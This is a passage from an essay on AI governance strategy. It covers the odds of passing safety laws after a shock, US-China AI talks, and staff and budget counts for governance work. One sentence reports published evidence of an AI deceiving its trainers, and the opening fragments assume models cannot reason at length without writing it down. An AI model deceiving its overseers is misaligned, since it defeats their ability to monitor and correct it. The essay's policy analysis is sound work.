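- Models could not do too much reasoning without writing it down.
- Government auditors would work inside the companies, which could quickly challenge politically motivated decisions in court.

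The histories of the collision warning device and the meat rule support this strategy, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why it may be worth the effort. Suppose the text of a strict law is ready, and the law has a 2% chance of passing in the next two years without a new shock and a 30% chance with one. If the chance of a shock is one in four, the law's overall chance of passing is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 30% = 9%, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the case where a shock occurs. The essay on political will warns about how officials interpret such events. Many safety researchers had expected that evidence of an AI deceiving its trainers would stop development. When Anthropic published such evidence, experts spent the following days arguing about whether it counted.

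Six months is also much longer than the 60 to 90 days Amodei has proposed, and nobody has shown what either delay would prevent. Researchers could study that before the next shock, since a committee is unlikely to have time afterwards.

### The dialogue with China

The steps the United States and China have agreed on so far need no inspection. In September the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold AI talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's infrastructure and each government had to judge whether the attack was deliberate. An investor quoted in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) said the channel's value will depend on what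 counts as an incident and who answers.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither side has explained how it would verify compliance. Trump spoke against global AI rules the same day (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

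Before the meeting, Bessent had also said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would give researchers a modest opportunity to contribute, because a common format for test results could help both governments without exposing model weights. A treaty seems less likely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that arms control for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

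The Cold War gives some reason to think that rivals can agree on safety measures. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and on the partial test ban less than two months later. But by then both governments had lived through a crisis that might have killed their own populations, and the ban covered only tests they could detect from a distance. Julian Gewirtz, a China specialist who worked on President Biden's National Security Council, told 80,000 Hours that Beijing's own sense of the danger would do most to change its approach. He thinks the next most important influence would be seeing the United States regulate AI at home, because accepting that sacrifice would show that Washington takes the risk seriously. If he is right, domestic laws have a diplomatic benefit that a project-by-project ranking leaves out.

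### How many people and how much money

Counts of staff and spending give a rough idea of which work is neglected:

| Work | People or yearly money |
|---|---|
| AI governance research in the United States, 2025 | 202.5 full-time staff |
| AI governance advocacy in the United States, 2025 | 55.75 full-time staff |
| Non-technical AI safety organisations worldwide, 2025 | About 45 organisations and 500 people |
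| Compute verification worldwide | About 50 engineers |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million |
| CAISSI, the American counterpart | $10–15 million |

The two staff counts agree fairly well, since the United States would have about half of the world's 500. Both are small compared with the size of similar causes. Climate Action Network alone has more than 2,500 member organisations, although the climate movement is decades older and this compares a whole network with specialist groups. Industry has far more people lobbying policymakers. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists working on the EU's digital laws in 2025, more than the European Parliament's 720 members.

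The government figures are uncertain. The budget of CAISI, the American agency, is $10 million a year according to Mint and about $15 million according to 80,000 Hours. The British institute's £66 million is about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound, which is six to nine times the American budget. Because the American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, the British government spends roughly 50 to 70 times as much relative to its economy. An extra $1 million would raise the American budget by 7–10% and the British one by about 1%. The $84 million that Fist and colleagues recommend would bring CAISI about level with its British counterpart in cash, but not relative to the size of the economy.

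By the same calculation, five more engineers would enlarge the field of compute verification by a tenth. The figures do not measure what those engineers would achieve. Comparable counts do not seem to exist for incident reporting, audit methods or the concentration of power. Milton's estimate may also omit engineers inside AI companies and intelligence agencies, because their employers have reasons to keep such work quiet.

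For some of this work, founders may be scarcer than money. Muehlhauser, who now leads grantmaking on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that the world lacks organisations to investigate AI incidents and check developers' safety claims, and that many such projects could attract substantial funding if someone were willing to start them. In 2021 he could not find enough good grants because nobody agreed on what to aim for. Five years later he can name the organisations he wants, but too few people are available to found them.
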